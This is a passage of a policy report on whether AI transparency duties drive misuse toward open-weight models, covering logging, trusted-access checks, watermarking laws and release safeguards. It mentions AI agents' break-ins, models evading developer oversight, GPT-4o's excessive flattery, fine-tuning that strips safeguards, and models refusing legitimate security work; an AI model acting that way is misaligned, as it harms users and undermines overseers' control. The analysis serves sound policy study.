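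A sexual conversation with a fictional adult is very different from a sexual image of a real person made without consent. Both counts of modified models cover text models, so neither shows what share of such images comes from open-weight generators, modified copies or closed services. The reasoning of Kapoor and colleagues, described earlier, makes it likely that open-weight generators add greatly to this harm, but it does not show how many abusers moved to them from a closed service, or why.

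Police could help answer the question by recording which models they find on offenders' devices. The EU's machine-readable marks could also help, since a marked image probably came from a service or program that follows the marking rule. An unmarked image is harder to interpret, because the offender may have removed the mark. The EU's ban on systems that make such images, in force since 2 December, will complicate any comparison, because some abusers will leave covered services because of the ban rather than the marking rule.

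### Why reports of misuse favour mainstream services

Most detailed reports of AI misuse come from companies that examine their own services. Mishcon de Reya, summarizing Anthropic's first year of threat reports, points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated offenders may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid detection, so the reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

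The bias could be large. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 offenders use AI, half on covered services and half on outside models. If investigators identify the model in 20% of cases on covered services and 2% of cases on outside models, they record 100 cases on covered services and 10 on outside models. Covered services would then account for 91% of recorded cases, although only half of the offenders used them.

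Displacement would also be easy to mistake for success. If 100 of those offenders moved from covered services to outside models, recorded misuse would fall from 110 cases to 92, with 80 on covered services and 12 elsewhere, even though no offender had stopped. A drop in the abuse a developer reports after a new rule therefore doesn't show that the rule deterred anyone.

Research on forums avoids part of this problem because people there discuss every kind of model. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 relevant ones. Most were promotions for applications, and the rest gave advice on running models locally. But careful offenders may never post. Check Point Research thinks more capable offenders leave far fewer traces in open forums, and Sophos suspects that some are experimenting quietly elsewhere.

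Investigators who start from an attack can catch offenders using any model, but they often cannot tell which model was used. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, and it did not name another. The criminals could have used an outside model or a rival company's closed service.

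The evidence therefore suggests that many offenders were still using mainstream models in the first half of 2026, including some with the resources to switch, so a rule that drove them to other models could do real damage. The proportion is unknown, and it has probably fallen since as open-weight models have become cheaper and better.

### Has anyone left because of a transparency rule?

None of these reports describes an offender who left a service because of a transparency rule. The forum users whom Check Point Research observed cited moderation, account bans and privacy as their reasons for running models themselves. Moderation and bans come from companies' own policies. The wish for privacy is closer to what critics predict, because it includes not wanting records kept, but companies already choose to keep those records.

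The lack of a recorded case is fairly weak evidence that transparency rules don't push offenders toward unregulated models. Check Point's observations end in February 2026, before any of the EU's labelling duties applied, and the AI Act's logging duty will not begin until December 2027. Most of the later reports concern hacking, where marking text or images as AI-generated makes little difference. Researchers have looked least closely at the offenders with the most reason to avoid such marks, such as people who fake videos or run romance scams.

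Influence campaigns would be a good place to look. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a pro-Russian campaign that apparently used AI to clone the voices of real journalists and add false commentary to genuine news footage. Google suspected cloning because the voices matched so closely, but did not identify the tool. People behind a campaign like this have much to lose from a mark that any newsroom can check. If they wrote, in forum posts or recovered messages from after August 2026, that they had changed tools because of marking, that would be the first direct evidence of the displacement critics expect. Investigators could also compare fakes from before and after that date to see whether the same groups had switched from services that now add marks to tools that do not.

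## Designs that give users less reason to leave overseen services

Since many offenders still use mainstream services, a transparency rule does more good if it gives them no new reason to leave. Lawmakers can apply the rule to developers' documentation rather than users' sessions, limit what logs contain, or exempt small developers. Companies have also begun to ask for proof of identity only when someone seeks a dangerous capability.

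### Duties on publications and reports

California's SB 53 regulates what developers publish and what they report to the state, so it doesn't change users' chats. That should keep both the displacement share (m) and deterrence (q) close to zero. The law can do good only by lowering h1, the harm from each risky use that stays on the service. For example, a developer might improve its safeguards because outsiders will read about them.

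The state also learns things that users' chat logs could not reveal. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a law that requires large developers to periodically send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who reasonably report a substantial danger. A regulator could therefore hear of a problem before the public has used the model.

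This approach is weak because the state mostly has to trust what developers tell it. SB 53 does not specify which tests a safety framework must contain, and legislators removed a provision for outside audits before passing it. Developers must report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model's deceptive behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. They might not have to report break-ins like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026, if nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that the high reporting threshold could leave governments with too little information to address later harms.

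These documents have even less bearing on ordinary crime. Someone who runs romance scams through a chatbot appears in none of them. Disclosure can at most make the developer more likely to look for such users, and no study seems to have measured whether SB 53 has had that effect.

A labelling duty has to affect the user's output, but a developer can limit what the label reveals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the watermark in Claude's text contains no information about the user or the conversation. Only certain organisations can currently use the detector, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and schools. These limits give someone who fears being traced less reason to switch to an unmarked tool, but restricting the detector also means that a pensioner who receives a suspicious message cannot check it herself.

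### Logs with limits

Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look like ordinary work if each request is judged alone. A service would miss these patterns if it erased every chat immediately, but keeping every chat forever would give honest users a reason to leave.

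Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required business customers who use its most capable models to let it store their chats for 30 days. Employees normally cannot read the stored chats, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after software has flagged it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the chats after 30 days unless software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. When software developers use OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although a log of events need not contain whole conversations.

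A company can also study how people use its models without reading their chats. Anthropic's system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, works in stages:

1. An AI model summarises the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar conversations and discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
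3. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

An analyst then sees how many people asked for help with, say, debugging code. To test accuracy, the researchers gave Clio 19,476 invented chats on known topics. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited an analysis of 5,000 real conversations and found no group with private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so expense is not a major obstacle.

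Anthropic ran these tests on its own system. In an outside study, *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical facts from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic reports, however, that outside testers could not identify any users in an audit of the system.

Aggregate usage data can expose misuse. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned it. Anthropic must have traced the network to particular accounts to ban it, so a system built on aggregate data still needs a controlled way to identify individual accounts.

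Two invented conversations show how these parts could work together. On 1 March, a woman asks a chatbot whether her brother can drink alcohol while taking a painkiller. The software finds nothing to flag. No employee can open the chat, and an analyst sees it only as one more conversation in a group about medicine safety. The service deletes the chat on 31 March.

Someone else asks on 1 March how a hospital's remote-login software works. On 8 March they ask which versions have a known flaw, and on 15 March they ask for code that exploits it. Each request comes from a different account, and a student or a security tester could easily have sent it. The service's software detects that the accounts share a payment card and flags all three chats. A reviewer opens them and sees that the last one names a hospital. The reviewer's access is recorded in a log. The service closes the accounts and keeps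 those chats beyond 30 days.

Even with such limits, reviewers will mostly open harmless people's conversations. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month, of which 1,000 are seriously dangerous. If the software flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 900 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Privacy advocates can also object that the law can override a deletion date. In 2025, a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had already deleted, and both companies' current rules make an exception for legal demands. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Anthropic's 30-day period matches one in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, which brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". However, that framework concerns access to models, so the match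 is weak evidence that officials will see customers' chats.

These designs can leave investigators with too little information. Totals can show that a kind of misuse exists but not who is responsible, and Clio removes small groups, so a lone offender does not appear in its results. If detectives learn of an attack two months later, the service will already have deleted every chat it did not flag.

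#### Logs that the customer holds

The clearest evidence that logs deter users comes from businesses with no criminal purpose. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the 30-day retention rule because of their privacy obligations. This fits the earlier suggestion that logs might mostly drive away low-risk users. But the rule was Anthropic's policy rather than a law, and it did not apply to the company's older models, so these firms could avoid it without leaving Anthropic.

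Competition soon led developers to offer alternatives. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's policy of requiring data logs. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems let a business keep its chats in cloud storage it controls, while the developer's software looks for suspicious patterns across those chats.

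OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs differ in who learns about a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company receives the category and severity of an alert but not the chat, and can use this to decide whether to act. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, with no need for Anthropic's staff to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find people to deal with the alerts.

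Anthropic's arrangement works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details, since the bank wants to know and can act. It would work badly if the customer were a front company for criminals, because the criminals would receive the warnings about themselves. Anthropic reduces that risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations. OpenAI's arrangement alerts OpenAI even if the customer is dishonest, but its staff must judge the case without seeing the evidence. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals and incident handling among the remaining difficulties.

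Neither system gives ordinary consumers more privacy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic designed its version for businesses. Consumers who dislike logging still have the same reasons to leave overseen services.

Whether a limited log is better than a strict one depends on how dangerous outside models are. Suppose each risky use caused one unit of harm before either rule. Suppose also that under a strict log, 20% of these uses move to outside models, 5% stop, and each remaining use causes 0.7 units, while under a limited log, 5% move, 3% stop, and each remaining use causes 0.75. If a use that moves causes 1.5 units, the average harm per original use is 0.825 units with the strict log and 0.765 with the limited one, so the limited log is better even though it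 reduces harm less among the uses that stay. If outside models are weak and a use that moves causes only 0.6 units, the strict log is better, at 0.645 compared with 0.72.

### Identity checks for dangerous capabilities

An AI developer cannot always tell from its logs whether a user who wants to break into a computer is an attacker or a tester hired by the computer's owner. Trusted-access programmes deal with this by giving most people a model with strict safeguards and relaxing the safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. These are company programmes, not transparency rules, but a law could use the same approach.

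Anthropic introduced its version in June 2026 by releasing one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to an older, less capable model. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this split. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams and life scientists can apply for access through separate programmes.

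Most users never meet the identity check, so it should displace little ordinary use. Those who do meet it want the capabilities in which outside models are weakest. An attacker who fails the check and downloads a model therefore gets less help than Mythos would have given, which keeps hu down for these requests. This advantage lasts only until open-weight models can do the same work. After that, the check burdens honest users and hinders few attackers, so a company has to keep updating which uses require it. Anthropic did this in September, when it allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws but not to write code that exploits them.

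#### Who qualifies

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. Its middle tier covers penetration testing, in which someone looks for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
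| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised industry credential can apply for the middle tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and shows evidence of recent work. Participants must also accept data retention unless they already have an exemption.

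OpenAI has offered access more widely than Anthropic. In April, Anthropic's most capable model was available to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was then expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published software flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a demonstration of the flaw unless the user was a verified defender. Only the most permissive model would run the demonstration against a live system.

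In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says that approved individuals can use them, as well as organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations. Individuals must also use a physical security key to log in.

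#### Whether legitimate researchers lose out

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model with Daybreak Blue access completed 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red completed 95%. The test contained only the most sensitive kind of request, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful for everyday defence, but a researcher who needs help with such requests gets almost none without Daybreak Red.

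Independent researchers have a harder time with Anthropic, because individuals cannot apply for its two higher tiers. Someone who works alone developing exploits to report to software makers has to join an organisation or use another model. Government bodies have had trouble getting access too. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Mythos. In September, Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations.

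Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects, so the scale of the problem is unknown. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It has also made its general safeguards more precise, and it expected them to interrupt coding sessions over cybersecurity about 60% less often with Fable 5.1. A researcher rejected by both companies could still turn to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI found would help develop cyberattacks. The break-even model doesn't include this displacement of useful work.

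CEPS also objects that the early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. If defenders have about six months before open models catch up, a small hospital without access gains little from that time. Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warns that organisations with access to powerful cyber models may become targets for attackers, according to Techzine. The market in stolen API keys makes this a serious concern. To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires stronger login security and, for now, the replacement of API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

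### Thresholds that spare small developers

A rule can also apply only to developers above a certain size, so that start-ups do not have to pay for legal staff before they have customers. But risky users could move to the models the rule does not cover. Which models those are depends on whether lawmakers measure size by computing power, revenue or number of users.

Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that when California passed SB 53, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its computing limit. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government tests had found them far easier to manipulate than similar American models. The limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 1.6 times the limit today can be matched in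 a year by a new one that takes 0.8 times the limit, which the law won't cover. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must therefore report every year on whether the thresholds need to change.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a developer that gives its models away may earn almost nothing from a very capable one. Most of SB 53's duties apply only when a developer exceeds both a revenue limit and a training-compute limit, which spares more companies but leaves out any model that falls below either limit.

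The number of users measures how many people a service can affect. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this number to decide which platforms have its heaviest duties, setting the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a small service can still do serious harm, as the role-play service with about 14,000 users did.

Developers exempt from a rule attract users only if those users notice what they are avoiding. Nobody picks a chatbot because its developer is too small to have to publish a safety framework, so a size threshold does little damage in a disclosure rule. But if a rule requiring watermarks or logs exempted small developers, fraudsters would know where they could find tools without them. The AI Act's marking duty avoids this gap because it applies to providers of any size.

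Even then, ordinary users who dislike watermarks might move to another well-known service, as viewers did when they left Pornhub over age checks. That service would probably exceed a limit based on the number of users. A small service that attracted many users would also pass such a limit and become covered. Under a limit based on training, gaining users would not bring a service under the rules, because the computing used to train a model stays the same however many people move to it.

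## Rules that reach open-weight, offshore and underground use

Some people will leave overseen services however carefully lawmakers design a rule, and others never used them. Some rules apply wherever a model runs, and in the break-even model these lower hu, the harm from each use on an outside model. In the earlier case, about 42% of risky use could move before a rule did net damage. If rules that apply everywhere cut hu from 1.5 to 1.2, that share rises to 67%. They can also reduce harm from offenders who had always used outside models.

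### Websites that host models

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act, a labelling law separate from SB 53, has required developers to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make. It does not cover text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. An amendment, AB 853, extends the law to websites and apps that let Californians download a system's source code or weights. From 1 January 2027, these hosts must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required marks, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

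Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more amendments on 30 September 2026. Neither rewords the hosting ban, but SB 1000 probably widens it. The marking duty used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which excluded most of what hobbyists upload. The final text of SB 1000 removes that threshold with immediate effect (CalMatters, 2026). The other amendment, AB 2713, changes only the duties of large online platforms (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). The hosting ban also seems to cover bare models, which the EU's marking duty does not, because its wording includes weights.

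Suppose someone deletes the marking code from an image generator and uploads the result. A researcher finds that the pictures it generates carry no mark and tells the host. Because the host now knows, it must remove the file or stop offering it to Californians. If it does neither, the state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation.

Without the researcher, little might happen, because AB 853 does not require hosts to test uploads. A host that never checks can truthfully say it did not know. Checking is also hard. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break the sites' policies.

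The penalty for hosts is also light. The clause that counts each day as a separate violation lists developers, large platforms and camera makers, but not hosts. A host that kept an unmarked model online for 100 days might owe $5,000, while a developer in breach for as long would owe $500,000. A court could still count each model or download as a separate violation.

An open-weight model can also meet a hosting platform's requirements and still produce unmarked pictures when someone runs it on their own computer. Some marking methods depend on separate code that runs while the model generates its output, and Casper and colleagues note that users can disable this code. SB 1000 requires the mark in a finished picture to be extremely hard to remove, but sets no such standard for the code that adds it.

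Copies limit the ban further, because a modified model often stays available elsewhere after one host removes it. Each host needs its own warning, and a host abroad may ignore California law. The ban would also apply to almost none of the modified models that 10a Labs and Lin and colleagues counted, because those models produce text, which the Act does not require to be marked.

If the main hosts remove unmarked image generators, casual misuse could still fall, because anyone who wants one will have to search harder and trust a file from a stranger. Age checks in Britain were similarly harder to avoid because all the leading adult sites had them.

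SB 1000 also gives the original developer 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice if it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using and offering the system, and to report back. If the licensee refuses or doesn't answer, the developer must tell the attorney general. Developers do not have to look for violations.

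This procedure could work against a company that sells a picture app under its own name, but it does little about an anonymous hobbyist, whose copy keeps running after the licence ends. Even so, the industry group TechNet complained that the June version of the bill made developers police other people's compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

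### Marks on genuine pictures

California is also trying to make unmarked fakes less useful. From January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect marks that follow common standards and show users whether a picture came from an AI system or a camera. They must not knowingly strip the marks. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must mark what they record by default.

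Cameras can mark the pictures they take, and a picture from a fraudster's generator would lack that mark. As more genuine pictures carry it, viewers have more reason to doubt pictures without it, so the fraudster gains less by switching to a generator that doesn't label its output. Marking genuine pictures requires neither control of the model nor the fraudster's cooperation, so it is one of the few labelling measures that could work against a program on a private laptop.

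Marking photos in the camera will take years to have much effect, because people keep their old phones. Until then, a missing mark means very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that screenshots and file compression can easily strip watermarks. Someone can also discredit genuine photographic evidence by running it through an AI system that returns it almost unchanged but with an AI mark. Or they could make a fake look authentic by photographing it on a screen with a camera that marks its photos.

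Some of the costliest frauds may never pass through a platform that has to check content. The committee describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. The platform duty covers content distributed to other users, so it probably doesn't apply to a live private call.

### Duties on the organisation that uses a model

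When the AI Act requires a bank to give a customer an explanation, the requirement applies whichever model the bank uses. California applied the same principle to employers in September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists new laws that prohibit employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and require them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

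A warehouse that dismisses a worker on the advice of a program needs a human decision, regardless of whether the program runs on ChatGPT or a downloaded copy of Qwen. An employer is also easy to find because it has an address, a payroll and former employees who may complain.

Such a duty fails when a manager hides the use of AI, as many people at work already do, or approves every recommendation without reading it. An inspector could look for both by comparing the time spent on each decision with the length of the file, but only if the employer kept records.

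The same approach can work against private individuals who need something from a business. AB 1864, another of the California laws, requires gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to verify their customers' identities and check what they send out. A person who got dangerous instructions from a modified model would still need the material, and the model's missing safeguards and lack of logs wouldn't help them pass these checks. They could, however, try a supplier in a place that doesn't require them.

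For fraud, the equivalent point might be the bank transfer. Hacking has no obvious equivalent, since an attacker may need only a computer and a victim with outdated software.

#### People who modify models

Lawmakers could also regulate downstream developers, who adapt models that others built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the case for doing so. A laboratory might train its model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, but a downstream developer could undo that training, and rules that apply only to the laboratory would then have achieved little.

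They consider three options. A government could require downstream developers to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. It could instead make the original developer limit what others can change. Or it could add no new duties and rely on guidance and liability law, under which victims can sue for damages.

None of these is enough on its own. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and many know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. The original developer also cannot foresee every change. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original and downstream developers, and duties on original developers to reduce the risks from later modification. They would add direct duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable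 level.

That is sensible for companies. The role-play service described earlier has paying customers, so a regulator could fine it. But most producers of modified models have published only one each. A legal duty to test would have little effect on someone who uploads one file under a false name, and none on someone who never uploads it. To enforce the duty against people who keep their models to themselves, the authorities would have to search private computers, which would be hard to justify unless they suspected a serious crime.

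### Bans on harmful purposes

A ban on a harmful purpose can apply to every model. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent has been in force since 2 December. It has no open-source exemption, so an app maker cannot avoid it by publishing its code or building on an open-weight model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for leaving out a label. The ban is too new to have produced results.

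Enforcement seems most promising against apps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a report that boys in several US states had used "nudification" apps on photographs of classmates. Such websites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The committee says people have exploited open-source models to make the technology cheaper and easier to use, but a teenager who uploads a photograph to an app has not installed a model. If authorities close the app, at least some of its users will not bother to run a model themselves.

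More determined offenders will use modified open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite research which found that these had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The counts of modified models cover only text, so this finding on image models fills part of the gap. It doesn't show that these offenders left a supervised service, let alone that they left because of a transparency rule.

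The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to purely private use, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with a person who makes such an image at home. Criminal law can also cover the model used to make it. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill, current when they wrote in 2025, that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Police who found such a model on a suspect's computer could then act before any image circulated. Detection would still be difficult, because a model that runs offline sends no alerts.

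A purpose ban is also clearer for some tools than for others. An app that advertises that it can undress people in photos has one obvious use. A general image generator may be able to do the same thing, but it also makes illustrations and advertisements, so a regulator has to decide how much its developer should have done to prevent abuse.

### Safeguards before weights are public

Developers have far more control over an open-weight model before its release than after. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists protections that largely stop working once anyone can run a model independently, including request limits, access controls, watermarking and monitoring. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can reliably recall such a model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version.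 It cannot replace the copies people have downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

A law could therefore require certain steps before release. Casper and colleagues reviewed how well the available methods work and identified 16 open technical problems.

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. In several studies, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and made that knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

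However, one study found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and much less well on narrow topics or on general behaviour such as toxicity. It is also unclear whether developers can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping the closely related knowledge of how to defend them.

In one experiment, a filtered model that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. An AI agent with web access might find such a text itself. Casper and colleagues suspect that a filtered agent would search less well than one trained on the subject, just as a layperson would search less well than an expert, but they know of no direct test on large models.

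Filtering would do little about fraud. A persuasive email requires no specialist knowledge that a developer could leave out.

#### Making safeguards hard to remove

Developers also try to train models so that fine-tuning does not easily remove the safeguards. Inventors of such methods often report that a model resists thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

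Even a defence that resists thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to break. That could discourage a casual user, but because modified copies spread, the defence has to withstand the most skilled person who wants to break it.

#### Testing what an attacker could do

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune a copy on harmful examples and measure what the copy can do. This gives regulators some evidence of how dangerous the model could become, since a determined offender would use a copy modified this way.

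Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Governments could require more of these tests, but it is hard to define a thorough one, because a model that survives fine-tuning may fail when someone deletes parts of it or merges it with another model. If the law specified a single attack, developers could prepare for that one and neglect the rest.

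#### Releasing in stages

Developers can first offer a model to a few testers, then to the public through their own service, and only then publish the weights. During the first two stages they can watch for unexpected misuse and still change their plans. This needs no new technology, so a law could require it now.

More elaborate forms of partial release are far from ready. A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion.

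Staged release also helps only while no comparable model is freely available. If a laboratory spends six months watching how people use a model and a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable one in the second month, staging protects nobody from misuse of that capability during the remaining four months.

### Market access and government purchasing

Governments can also restrict a model after its release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine. The Commission had announced no such restriction by early December.

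Such an order could work against a hosted service that wants European customers. It would probably do much less against published weights, since Europeans could easily download even the Llama models that Meta withheld from the EU. A formal withdrawal would lead banks and hospitals to stop using a model because they fear legal trouble. Someone planning a fraud doesn't have that fear, so the model's remaining users could be riskier on average.

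De Gregorio notes that the Act applies to foreign developers when they make a model available in the EU, for example on Hugging Face. But a fine would be hard to collect from a developer with no European office or income.

Governments can also use their own purchasing to limit the use of open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of the Chinese models.

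These proposals are aimed at national security. If they became law, federal contractors would have to identify the models in their software, including in products they buy from others, and replace the Chinese ones. That could change the market for business software considerably, but it would have almost no direct effect on misuse, because the people who misuse models are generally not federal contractors.

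A purchasing rule could support transparency if it depended on a developer's conduct. For example, a government might buy only from developers that publish a training-data summary and mark their output. DeepSeek or Alibaba would then gain something by complying, which they would not under a ban based on a company's nationality.

### Agreement between countries

If countries adopted common rules, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid them. De Gregorio recommends shared standards for testing whether models can help with cyberattacks, faster exchange of intelligence about such attacks, and international norms against malicious use. He concedes that the norms would be difficult to enforce.

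The tests and the intelligence are useful even if only some countries take part. A warning from Japan about a new kind of attack helps a hospital in Spain whatever other governments do. Limits on release are much easier to undermine, because a single developer outside the agreement can publish a comparable model. Suppose four laboratories can build a model with some dangerous capability, and three agree to keep the weights private for a year. If the fourth publishes after a month, the agreement has delayed public access by one month. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an agreement without China would do little to delay access.

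### What open-model advocates fear

People who favour open models have three main worries about duties like these, the first of which is their effect on research. Casper and colleagues want stronger safeguards, but they point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

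The second is competition. De Gregorio argues that duties to monitor or control how people use a model implicitly favour closed developers, because an open-weight developer cannot see what happens after a download. His example is SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. A newer example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Because no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, the bill would in effect prohibit the release of the most powerful open-weight models if it covered them.

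The third worry is that a rule removing models from trusted hosts would push people who run these models for confidentiality towards services that keep records, or towards downloads they have no reason to trust.

These arguments come partly from companies that benefit financially when people use open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which all have this interest, helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised in July to build and share open tools. That interest does not make the arguments wrong, and the one about competition is correct as a matter of engineering.

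Objections to these rules apply to some duties much more than others. A ban on making intimate images of real people without their consent barely hinders researchers. A rule that a person must review dismissals lets an employer choose any model. SB 1000 even gives private users some protection by forbidding developers to make access to a system depend on personal information beyond what the law strictly requires.

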